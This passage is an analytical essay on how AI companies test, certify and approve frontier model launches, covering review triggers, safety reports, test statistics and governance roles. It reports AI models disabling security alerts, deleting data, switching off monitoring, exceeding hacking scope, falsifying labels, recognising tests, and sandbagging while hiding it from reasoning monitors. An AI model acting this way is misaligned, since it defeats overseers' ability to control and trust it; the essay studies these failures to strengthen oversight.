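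If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days run from that determination, which may come some time after staff began using the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployment decisions, but outsiders may learn the reasons only after weeks of use. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether any such decision still seems reasonable.

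In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework to require a safety case review before large-scale internal deployment of models that had reached its thresholds for AI research. It already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a relevant threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly requires a model at the High level for hacking to have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.

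All three companies' rules refer to large-scale use, and use can become large without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose twenty engineers try a new coding model on Monday, like it, and tell their colleagues. Someone connects it to the system that runs automated jobs, and two weeks later it is writing half the company's new code. If a reviewer then finds a problem, withdrawing the model will stop everyone's work, so the reviewer is under much more pressure to leave it in place than on the first Monday.

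Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and OpenAI disclosed that it had increased the share of computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer. A misaligned model writing that much code could hide inconvenient results or mislead researchers. Anthropic's policy recognises the danger that a model might tamper with the evidence the company uses to assess its safety. Reviewers who wait until a model is in heavy use may be relying on test code that the same model wrote.

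Keeping models away from staff until the review is complete would also have a drawback, since OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model by letting some employees use it. Certifying a model in steps, as is done with nuclear facilities, would help. The first step could be a small trial, with limits on its length, the number of users and the systems the model can reach.

### Five small updates

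Small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them triggering a review. In this invented example, reviewers clear a coding assistant in December after it solves 50% of the 400 tasks in a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The company treats 60% as a sign that a model may have reached the High threshold, and it requires a new review of any update that raises the score by five percentage points or more. The company then updates the assistant five times.

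| Update | Change | New score | Gain over previous version | Gain over last reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | More training on code | 53% | 3 points | 3 points |
| February | More time to reason before answering | 57% | 4 points | 7 points: review |
| March | Longer memory | 59% | 2 points | 2 points |
| April | Better tools for running programs | 63% | 4 points | 6 points: review |
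| May | Training to finish abandoned tasks | 66% | 3 points | 3 points |

If the company compares each update with the version before it, none reaches five points and nobody calls a review. By May the assistant has gained 16 points, more than three times the trigger, and it passed the 60% mark in April. Each team was honest about its own update, and the individual gains looked insignificant because chance alone can easily move a score by two or three points on a test of 400 tasks.

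If the company instead compares each update with the last version that reviewers cleared, it calls a review in February. The February version then becomes the baseline, and the April update triggers another review before the company releases a model that has passed 60%.

OpenAI's general rule would cover the April update, since the assistant may have reached a threshold that no existing report addresses. But someone has to notice that it may have reached the threshold, and the team that improved the tools sees only the four points from its own work.

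Fixed review dates can come too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal obligations, says risk assessment may take place throughout a model's life, including after deployment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says the company has committed, under EU rules, to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. For the assistant in the example, that review would fall in June, two months too late. The company must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. This requirement would work better here, provided someone considers the changes together.

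On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, as reported in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A fixed threshold applies whether a model reaches it in one big step or five small ones, so nobody would have to add up the small changes. A perplexity threshold would miss a change of access, though, because giving a model the company's passwords doesn't change its perplexity.

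### When the launched model is not the one the reviewers tested

Even a launch that goes to review can be only partly reviewed if the company tests one version of the model and releases another, which is sometimes deliberate. To estimate what an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. This is the right way to measure capability, but it doesn't show whether the refusals in the public version work. Reviewers need a second set of tests for that, on the version customers will get.

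Other differences arise by accident. A team might fix an annoying behaviour with a little more training after testing, or connect the model to customers' email in the last week before launch. OpenAI describes an agent used inside the company that was told not to send Slack messages, interpreted this to include monitoring notifications, and disabled security alerts. A test without Slack or live alerts would not have caught this.

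The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one would expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results were useful for comparing models. They were less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave after launch.

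A company can deal with the accidental differences fairly easily. Before the launch, someone outside the product team should compare the certified configuration with the one about to launch. If they differ, nobody authorises the launch until the reviewers have decided whether the old results still apply.

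## Preparing the evidence and certifying readiness

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. In between, its staff had to find out what the model could do, build protections, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk was small enough. OpenAI's framework calls for a report on capabilities and another on safeguards during this work.

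### What the model can do

The Capabilities Report starts with automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the scores, add anything that affects how to read them, and send the report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", a slower study in which outside experts probe the model or scientists run laboratory trials.

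The scores do not decide the matter by themselves, as the biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show. OpenAI used four tests for the High level and set the thresholds from the performance of human experts. These are three of them:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
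| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra scored either well below or well above the threshold on the last test, depending on how refusals are counted. OpenAI counts them as correct answers, because a model that refuses may still know the answer and an attacker might extract it. Under that rule, Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

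Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated hacking test that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test could not show the limit of its ability. OpenAI also worried that the answers had been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it built a chain of attacks that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the Critical threshold.

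### What the safeguards leave

The Safeguards Report lists the plausible ways in which the launch could lead to severe harm and matches each one to the safeguards meant to prevent it. It then reports how well those safeguards work, estimates the residual risk and notes any limitations in the evidence. OpenAI also chooses, for each safeguard, a way to measure it and a score it has to reach.

Astra could cause harm in two main ways. A criminal might use it to attack a well-defended system, or the model might break into something while pursuing an innocent task. To counter criminal use, OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, added classifiers (smaller programs that screen for misuse), set stricter limits for suspicious accounts and gave the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. It addressed the risk of break-ins during innocent tasks mainly by training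 the model to stay within its instructions, and it also used monitors that could stop a task.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company's post doesn't give the pass mark it had set. The tests also covered only one layer of protection, the model's own refusals. At that rate, Astra would still help with about 85 of every 1,000 similar requests. If a classifier that catches nine in ten attacks caught the same share of these, eight or nine would get through. But a disguise that fools the model may well fool the classifier too, so multiplying the two scores can make the protection look better than it is. Reviewers need results from tests of all the layers working together.

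A new model can also improve on one safeguard and get worse on another. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Such behaviour includes deleting cloud data without asking and switching off monitoring. But Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour, so monitors that depended on that reasoning caught less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline among the seven most important things to know about the launch, but the company decided that the better behaviour outweighed it.

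That may be right, but the two results are not independent. The monitor that counted the flags judged the model partly by its reasoning, so the count could have dropped from 73 to 34 partly because the reasoning revealed less. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in several of OpenAI's sabotage tests, which is somewhat reassuring.

### The three findings

Once the Safety Advisory Group has both reports, it can respond in one of three ways. If it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, it can recommend deployment. It can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of launch, such as one for fewer users.

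The request for more evidence is the most useful of these for an honest reviewer, because it lets the group admit that it doesn't know. Without it, reviewers who had only a weak test to go on would have to block or approve the launch without enough evidence to justify either decision. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable when a small test would answer the question, but it could discourage the group from asking for three more weeks when it needs them.

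OpenAI documents the group's decision and its reasons, and employees can request a summary, with limits for very sensitive information. The group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. Both practices help because the people who ran the tests are often the only ones who know how a result could mislead.

### Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic puts capabilities, safeguards and the case for going ahead in one document, the Risk Report. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires the report to explain how the company chose the threats it assessed, what its tests found about each model covered, and which protections were in place on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must also estimate the risk that remains from each threat after those protections. This estimate must be absolute, and Anthropic has promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk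 even if rival models already pose much the same risk.

The report's analysis ends with an overall assessment and the risk-benefit determination. Anthropic must also discuss any safeguards it has changed or failed to maintain since the last report, which makes it harder to describe a protection in one report and quietly drop it later.

Anthropic's own specialists draft the report. Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The drafters may revise the report in response, but the feedback also goes to the two executives who approve the report. Engineers had no similar channel on the night before the Challenger launch, when their objections stopped one level below the officials who could act on them. At least 200 Anthropic employees also see the final report without redactions, so a critic can check whether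 an objection made any difference.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the reports because they go further than system cards by giving an overall judgement of risk and the reasons for proceeding. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Internal critics reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they work for the same company.

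### Covering a launch between reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so most launches fall between reports. Suppose it publishes a report on 28 March and launches a new model on 20 April. The next full report might not come out until late September, after customers had used the model for five months.

Two documents fill the gap. Anthropic publishes a system card with the model. It must also publish an off-cycle analysis, explaining how the new model changes the earlier conclusions, if the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For instance, if the April model could plan a long laboratory procedure that no earlier model could manage, Anthropic would have to explain whether the old argument about biological weapons still held.

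Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly more capable". If it judges the April model to be only slightly better, the system card may be the only new public document about the launch, and the March report remains the latest full account of why the company thinks the risks are acceptable. After several modest releases in a row, the newest model could be much more capable than the one that account was written about.

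System cards also change after publication. OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026. It corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and explained more carefully what an absence of failures does and doesn't prove. These changes were improvements, and OpenAI logged them. But anyone who later wants to know what the decision-makers relied on needs the evidence as it stood on launch day, with corrections added separately.

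### Safety cases and Google DeepMind's reviews

Good test results may not show that a model is safe unless someone explains why they are enough. A safety case supplies that explanation. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases first, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them when deciding whether to develop a model as well as whether to deploy it. It noted that deployment can range from limited access through an API (a connection for other software) to publishing the weights.

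Google DeepMind builds its launch evidence around safety cases once a model has reached a relevant threshold. A reviewer of a safety case has to judge whether the argument supports its conclusion, as well as whether the model's evaluation scores are good.

In a hypothetical case, a company claims that its model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. It argues that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors catch people who get past the refusals, and that staff close those people's accounts before they learn enough to make a weapon. The company has strong test results for the refusals and the monitors, but nobody has tested whether staff close accounts quickly enough. A reviewer asks how long this takes and learns that it takes two days, while a patient user could get the whole procedure in an afternoon. The company's argument therefore fails, even though its safeguards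 passed every test it ran.

The argument also has to change as models improve. Anthropic expects that a company can at first rely mostly on a misaligned model being too weak to carry out sabotage. Once that is hard to maintain, the company needs evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive, or that staff would catch it. Those claims are harder to prove than a lack of ability. A model that can't write a working virus will fail every time it is tested, but honest behaviour in a thousand tests doesn't rule out that the model has a reason to behave differently in the next one.

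### What a usable certificate states

None of these documents is quite a readiness certificate, though together they contain most of what one would need. The person deciding on a launch should be able to read in a page or two what the reviewers are vouching for and what they are not. Here is an example certificate for an invented coding agent.

| Entry | What the certificate states |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Build 3.2 of 4 May, with instructions version 14 |
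| Permitted users | 2,000 business customers whose identities the company has checked |
| Permitted tools | Can read and edit files in the customer's project; no internet access and no passwords |
| Criteria met | Refuses at least 95% of requests in the attack test (result: 97%); no unauthorised deletions in 3,000 tests |
| Open issues | Sometimes reports running checks it skipped; the longest test lasted six hours, but customers may leave it working overnight |
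| Dissent | One reviewer wants a 48-hour test first; her full note is attached |
| Signatories | Head of testing, for the results; head of security, for the access limits |
| Lapses if | The company trains the model further, adds a tool or admits new kinds of user; after a serious incident; otherwise on 4 August |

The exact version matters because outside testers often test one slightly different from the one released. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked on what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. That is probably good enough if the last changes were small, but someone has to check that they were and sign to confirm it.

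Each signatory should vouch only for what they have examined, as NASA's engineers do when they certify privately owned spacecraft. If the head of security signs for the whole AI agent, readers will assume a security expert has looked at the deletion tests. The reviewer's dissent has to be in her own words, since a summary such as "some concerns about test length" would hide that she thinks the launch should wait.

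The executive can also use the open issues to decide what to do next. She could forbid overnight use until the longer test is finished, or accept the risk and record why. If the certificate had listed only the criteria met, she would have had no reason to ask about overnight use.

### When a certificate lapses

A readiness finding describes a model at one moment, and conditions can soon change. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses this by requiring the company to document why it has concluded that a model's risks are acceptable, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

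This is a good requirement because people write the conditions before they have any reason to bend them. If the argument for the coding agent depends on its having no internet access, the certificate can state in May that it becomes invalid if the agent gets internet access. When an important customer asks for web search in July, the product team can't present the change as a minor feature.

The framework doesn't make the approval expire, however. If something undermines the basis for accepting a model's risks and EU rules cover the model, OpenAI must revise its report, but the clause doesn't require it to withdraw or restrict the model in the meantime. OpenAI's training guidelines are stricter, since they call for pausing every run that relies on a broken safety argument. A launch certificate could work the same way. Reviewers would have a fixed period to renew it, and if they didn't, the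 company would return to the last configuration they cleared.

An end date is also useful, because people outside the company keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. The May tests may no longer describe what people can do with the agent in August, even if the company has changed nothing and no trigger has fired.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

The invented certificate records no unauthorised deletions in 3,000 tests. That is a good result, but the agent could still delete files without permission.

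Suppose the agent actually fails once in every 1,000 uses. It would then have a 99.9% chance of passing any one test, and its chance of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, which is about 5%. With a higher failure rate, a clean run would be even less likely. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean tests.)

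If customers use the agent 10 million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 unauthorised deletions a day. The real number could be much lower, perhaps zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. To rule out more than one a day with the same confidence, the company would need 30 million clean tests, equal to three days of customer use.

Even the 0.1% bound depends on the tests being independent. Suppose the testers got their 3,000 results by running 100 scenarios 30 times each. If the agent nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, they have learnt little more than they would from 100 tests, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 300,000 deletions a day.

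The tests also have to resemble real use, because a bound calculated for one situation may not hold in a slightly different one. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. When the prompt included a few sentences explaining the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, so the shortcut gives a bound of 0.015%. Without those sentences, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate 11 times as high as the bound.

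A larger gap appeared in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. In OpenAI's own hacking test, Astra never attacked the forbidden targets that OpenAI had planted. UK AISI instead simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks in its test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

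More tests would narrow the uncertainty, but the company would still have to decide whether to accept the risk. For a very useful tool, 10,000 deletions a day may be tolerable if customers can restore a deleted file with one click, but even ten may be too many if the files are hospital records. The decision depends on how bad a failure is, who suffers it, whether they agreed to the risk and what they would lose without the agent.

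The executive can also reduce the risk without changing the model. If she limits the agent to 10,000 uses a day, the same 0.1% allows about ten deletions a day. After ten days without a deletion, the company would have 100,000 clean uses and a bound of 0.003%, provided that it would have noticed any deletions. At 10 million uses a day, that bound still allows 300 deletions a day. Reviewers can calculate these figures, but they can't tell from them whether 300 deletions a day is acceptable.

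### Criteria that change after the results arrive

A pass means less if the company chose the pass mark after seeing the score. Companies often have honest reasons to change tests, because models become too capable for the old ones, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a reason is honest or just convenient.

For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology and added three new ones, which it considered more relevant to real threats. Astra stayed below the Critical level on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI was right to also publish the results of the retired tests one last time, because readers can then check whether changing the tests changed the conclusion. A company could make it a rule to run any new test alongside the old one for at least one launch.

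Definitions can change as well. Anthropic once had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and had committed, if a model reached it, to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In February 2026, as Williams and Freund describe, it replaced this with a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped the commitment. By July, Anthropic had a more detailed definition that also covered a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Each version may be clearer than the last, but "the research threshold" would have meant different things in January, March and July, so a certificate that cites it has to name the version of the policy.

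OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. The announcement is the most valuable of these conditions, because it stops reviewers from certifying against the lower standard while the public still believes the higher one applies.

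Some criteria have no numerical threshold. After reporting that Astra was harder to monitor, OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond "a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. The card doesn't say what the limit is. Unless OpenAI sets the limit before testing the next model, the reviewers will have to decide how much decline is too much when they already have the result.

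### Too little time to test

Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning at high volume for only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and the model so often recognised tests. UK AISI also reported limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors would work when Astra acted as an agent, as it does for many customers.

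OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing these limitations in the system card, but disclosure doesn't supply the missing evidence. The card came out the same day as the model, so readers learnt that the testers had wanted more time only when it was too late to extend testing before the launch.

OpenAI's own work also ran close to the deadline. On 1 September, the company said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release and that its internal testers were still carrying out a new wave of attacks. Two days later, the card reported that new rounds were complete. Nothing suggests that the tests revealed a serious problem, but OpenAI had published its conclusion before they finished, and reversing it would have been embarrassing.

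A company can protect testing time by making it one of the criteria. If the certificate requires ten days of outside testing and the testers get three, the reviewers have to list the criterion as unmet. The executive may still launch, but she has to openly take responsibility for the shorter testing, rather than leave it to be mentioned on a later page of the card.

### Models that recognise a test

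Reviewers want to know how a model behaves when it isn't being tested, but Astra's reasoning often mentions that it might be in a test. This happened in 9.6% of runs when OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, at the highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%.

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or worse. UK AISI couldn't tell whether Astra attacked outside targets partly because it had worked out that they were fake. If so, it might have left real ones alone. That possibility isn't very reassuring, because models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were in a simulation.

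OpenAI's main response is to make tests more like ordinary work. For the replay, it took real tasks, kept the conversation so far and let the new model take the next turn. It then showed another model the original and the replayed version and asked which was real. The judge picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When OpenAI removed every task in which Astra or its predecessor had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor.

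That check catches only the suspicions that a model writes down. Astra can solve harder problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes, so it may have had unrecorded suspicions in some of the remaining runs. As a firmer measure, OpenAI's training guidelines suggest that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which they block further progress, The Indian Express reported. Applied to launches, this would let reviewers declare a test uninformative and ask for a better one, instead of accepting its result with a caveat.

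### When reviewers cannot rule something out

Reviewers sometimes can't tell whether a model has a dangerous ability. In that situation, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra in August, as first reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests three and a half weeks later showed that the caution was justified.

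This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to launch, but it also means that some models will have safeguards they don't need and that researchers with legitimate questions will be refused more often.

A company will also follow the rule more readily when it can bear the consequences of crossing a threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, a higher level could require very expensive security measures or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company itself argued this gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached that level. The stricter the consequences, the more a reviewer should worry about pressure to find that a danger has been ruled out.

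Ruling out deliberate underperformance may also be getting harder. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would do the same unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to hide its abilities. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities therefore needs other evidence to support it, such as experts having tried hard to get a higher score and failed.

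## Who certifies and who gives the go at each company

OpenAI has different people judge the evidence on a model's readiness and decide whether to launch it. Anthropic gives both jobs to the same two executives, and Google sends its models to a forum that reviews and approves them. These differences matter most when the evidence is doubtful and someone wants to launch anyway.

### OpenAI's advisory group

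OpenAI describes its arrangement in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. It is rewriting the framework but was still applying it in September 2026, when it rated Astra as Critical. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the same appendix for details of how the company governs deployment.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group assesses each launch the framework covers. It also helps set the criteria for those assessments, by approving the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and by reviewing proposed changes to the framework.

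The group sends its recommendations to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the go/no-go decision, accepts any residual risk and has to find the resources to carry out the framework. They also appoint the group's members and chair.

Members serve for one year, and leadership can then reappoint them. OpenAI also expects the chair to rotate. The company sensibly wants both fresh perspectives and some continuity, but short terms also make it easy to drop a member who objects to launches. If someone joins in January and objects to launches in May and October, the chief executive can let her term end in December without dismissing her or giving a reason. The remaining members may then be less willing to object.

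The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI doesn't specify whether members vote or how many must take part, and Appendix B doesn't require the chair to report dissenting views to the chief executive. If five of seven members thought a model's safeguards were too weak, a chair who disagreed could still recommend the launch without mentioning their objection. The US Department of Energy, by contrast, lets members of its review teams include a minority opinion in the report.

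### When the group and the chief executive disagree

On paper, the group at OpenAI assesses the risk and someone else decides whether to accept it. This separation is weaker than it looks, partly because leadership can decide without the group. Two of OpenAI's rules are also in tension when the group objects.

OpenAI's rules require a model at the High threshold to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment, and the group is responsible for assessing whether they do. The rules also give leadership all final decisions. If the group finds a model's safeguards inadequate but the chief executive wants to launch, whether the launch complies with the framework depends on whether the group's finding is binding. If it is, the launch would break the framework. If the chief executive can replace it with a different finding, the launch would comply, but the chief executive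 would have both certified the model and authorised its launch.

The second reading fits the text better, because the group sends its findings to leadership as recommendations, which leadership may reject. On that reading, the separation holds only while the group and the chief executive agree.

Who gives the go at OpenAI could matter in law, because the company uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's requirements. The framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. But the company's written justification for accepting a model's risks only has to be "informed by" the advisory group's recommendations. An executive who read a recommendation to wait and rejected it could still claim to have met that requirement.

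OpenAI now describes the group's role more loosely. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment. In its 18 November 2026 post about its three stages of development, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The looser wording could reflect the many research decisions that never needed the group's attention, but the rewritten framework will have to make clear which reviews are compulsory.

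Appendix B also doesn't limit whom the chief executive can designate, so the delegate could be the launch's own executive sponsor. If the head of a product division were the delegate for a model she had already promised to customers, the person with the most to gain from a go would be making the decision. OpenAI could prevent this with a one-sentence rule.

OpenAI does hold models back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The head of safety systems explained that decision to the press, but outsiders can't tell from that whether the advisory group recommended it or how readily the chief executive agreed.

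### Who prepares OpenAI's evidence

The advisory group relies on the staff who run the tests and write the reports. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026).

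The two sides agree that the work is divided by subject, but disagree about whether the team still exists. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. This worry is reasonable, because some dangers involve more than one subject. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were good at hacking and also went outside the limits of their test. A specialist who measured only their hacking skill would have missed the second problem.

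Jain can put the findings together. If she doesn't, the advisory group may be the first to see them side by side, after the reports are finished and close to launch.

### Anthropic's two executives

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer determine whether the risk assessment in the Risk Report is adequate. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, they also decide on any deployment or development plans that follow from it.

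Two Anthropic executives therefore share the decision, and both must judge the assessment as well as the launch, whereas a member of OpenAI's advisory group can assess the test results and leave the launch to someone else. If a sabotage test gives an unclear result a week before a planned launch, each executive knows how much the company would lose if they called the assessment inadequate.

The second person still adds some protection. The policy makes the officer responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions, and separate wording suggests that both people must approve. If so, either of them can stop a launch, and the officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, which the chief executive can overrule. But Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the two disagree. It also doesn't say who appoints the officer or whom the officer reports to, and the officer would find it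 hard to use a veto against someone who could replace them.

The officer's listed duties, which are not exhaustive, are to:

- propose updates to the policy as needed;
- approve relevant decisions on developing or deploying models, based on the risk assessments;
- check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy;
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
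- receive and deal with reports that the company may have broken the policy;
- decide how to interpret and apply the policy.

The same officer helps write the rules, interprets them, approves launches under them and hears complaints about breaches. If an engineer believes a model was released to customers based on a badly designed test, one of the people she could complain to is the officer who approved the launch.

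Anthropic staff can report anonymously and choose who receives the report. The possible recipients include at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. For complaints about the officer's own conduct, the possible recipients must include a board member. A revised reporting policy published in March 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026).

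Anthropic has also disclosed lapses. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Its judgment that the lapses posed minimal risk may be correct, but the company was assessing its own conduct.

The officer's power to interpret the policy can affect who has to approve a launch. Normally the two executives' approval is enough. But Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, must also approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much the same danger anyway. Under the policy, the officer makes judgement calls such as whether a case depends heavily on that argument.

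Evidence can be just as open to interpretation. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold the company then used for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this threshold out with confidence was becoming hard and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, which was a good way to handle the doubt. But the more subjective an assessment is, the more the result depends on who makes it and what else that person has to decide.

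The policy is less clear about launches between Risk Reports. The officer must still approve relevant decisions, but the full sequence of drafting, internal criticism and joint approval applies only to the Risk Reports. Anthropic may well follow the same steps for a major launch, but the policy doesn't commit it to doing so.

### Google DeepMind's launch forum

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews and approves model launches. Applications that use the models go through separate reviews. A model that passes the forum can therefore face another review before Google lets it click through web pages for Chrome users. The second review is useful because people who review only the model can't foresee every product.

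Google doesn't name the forum's chair or members, or explain how they settle disagreements, so it is unclear how separate certifying readiness is from authorising the launch. Safety specialists on the forum could each have to agree to a launch, which would give them real control over certification, or they could only advise a product manager who makes the decision. Either arrangement would fit Google's description of a forum that approves releases.

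Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. The council advises on the long-term risks and benefits of more general AI.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets out the criteria for accepting risk. If a model hasn't reached any of the framework's capability levels, Google deems the severe risks acceptable without having to weigh them case by case. If it has, Google must judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. For misuse, Google can consider how widely it will release the model and whether other public models are as capable and have fewer protections.

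Some of Google's criteria also require weighing a model's benefits. Google can accept the security of a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. More generally, it wants safeguards to be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation". Google's reviewers therefore make part of the launch decision when they find a model ready, much as OpenAI's do when they judge which safeguards are sufficient.

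Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly assigned the review of safety cases to "the appropriate corporate governance body". This wording lets a large company reorganise without rewriting its framework, but outsiders can't tell from it who is accountable for a particular approval. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, finds the April version an improvement overall but calls its new governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

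The people in charge have changed since Google described the forum in February. Google overhauled DeepMind during 2026, and DeepMind's founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stepped aside (Khaleej Times, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, 2026). The forum may have had new members or answered to different managers by the time Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

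Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, puts Google's safety and security report on Argon at 217 pages, but complains of often having no way to tell what the scores meant. The shorter model card states that results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds", but this statement doesn't show how strict those thresholds were.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

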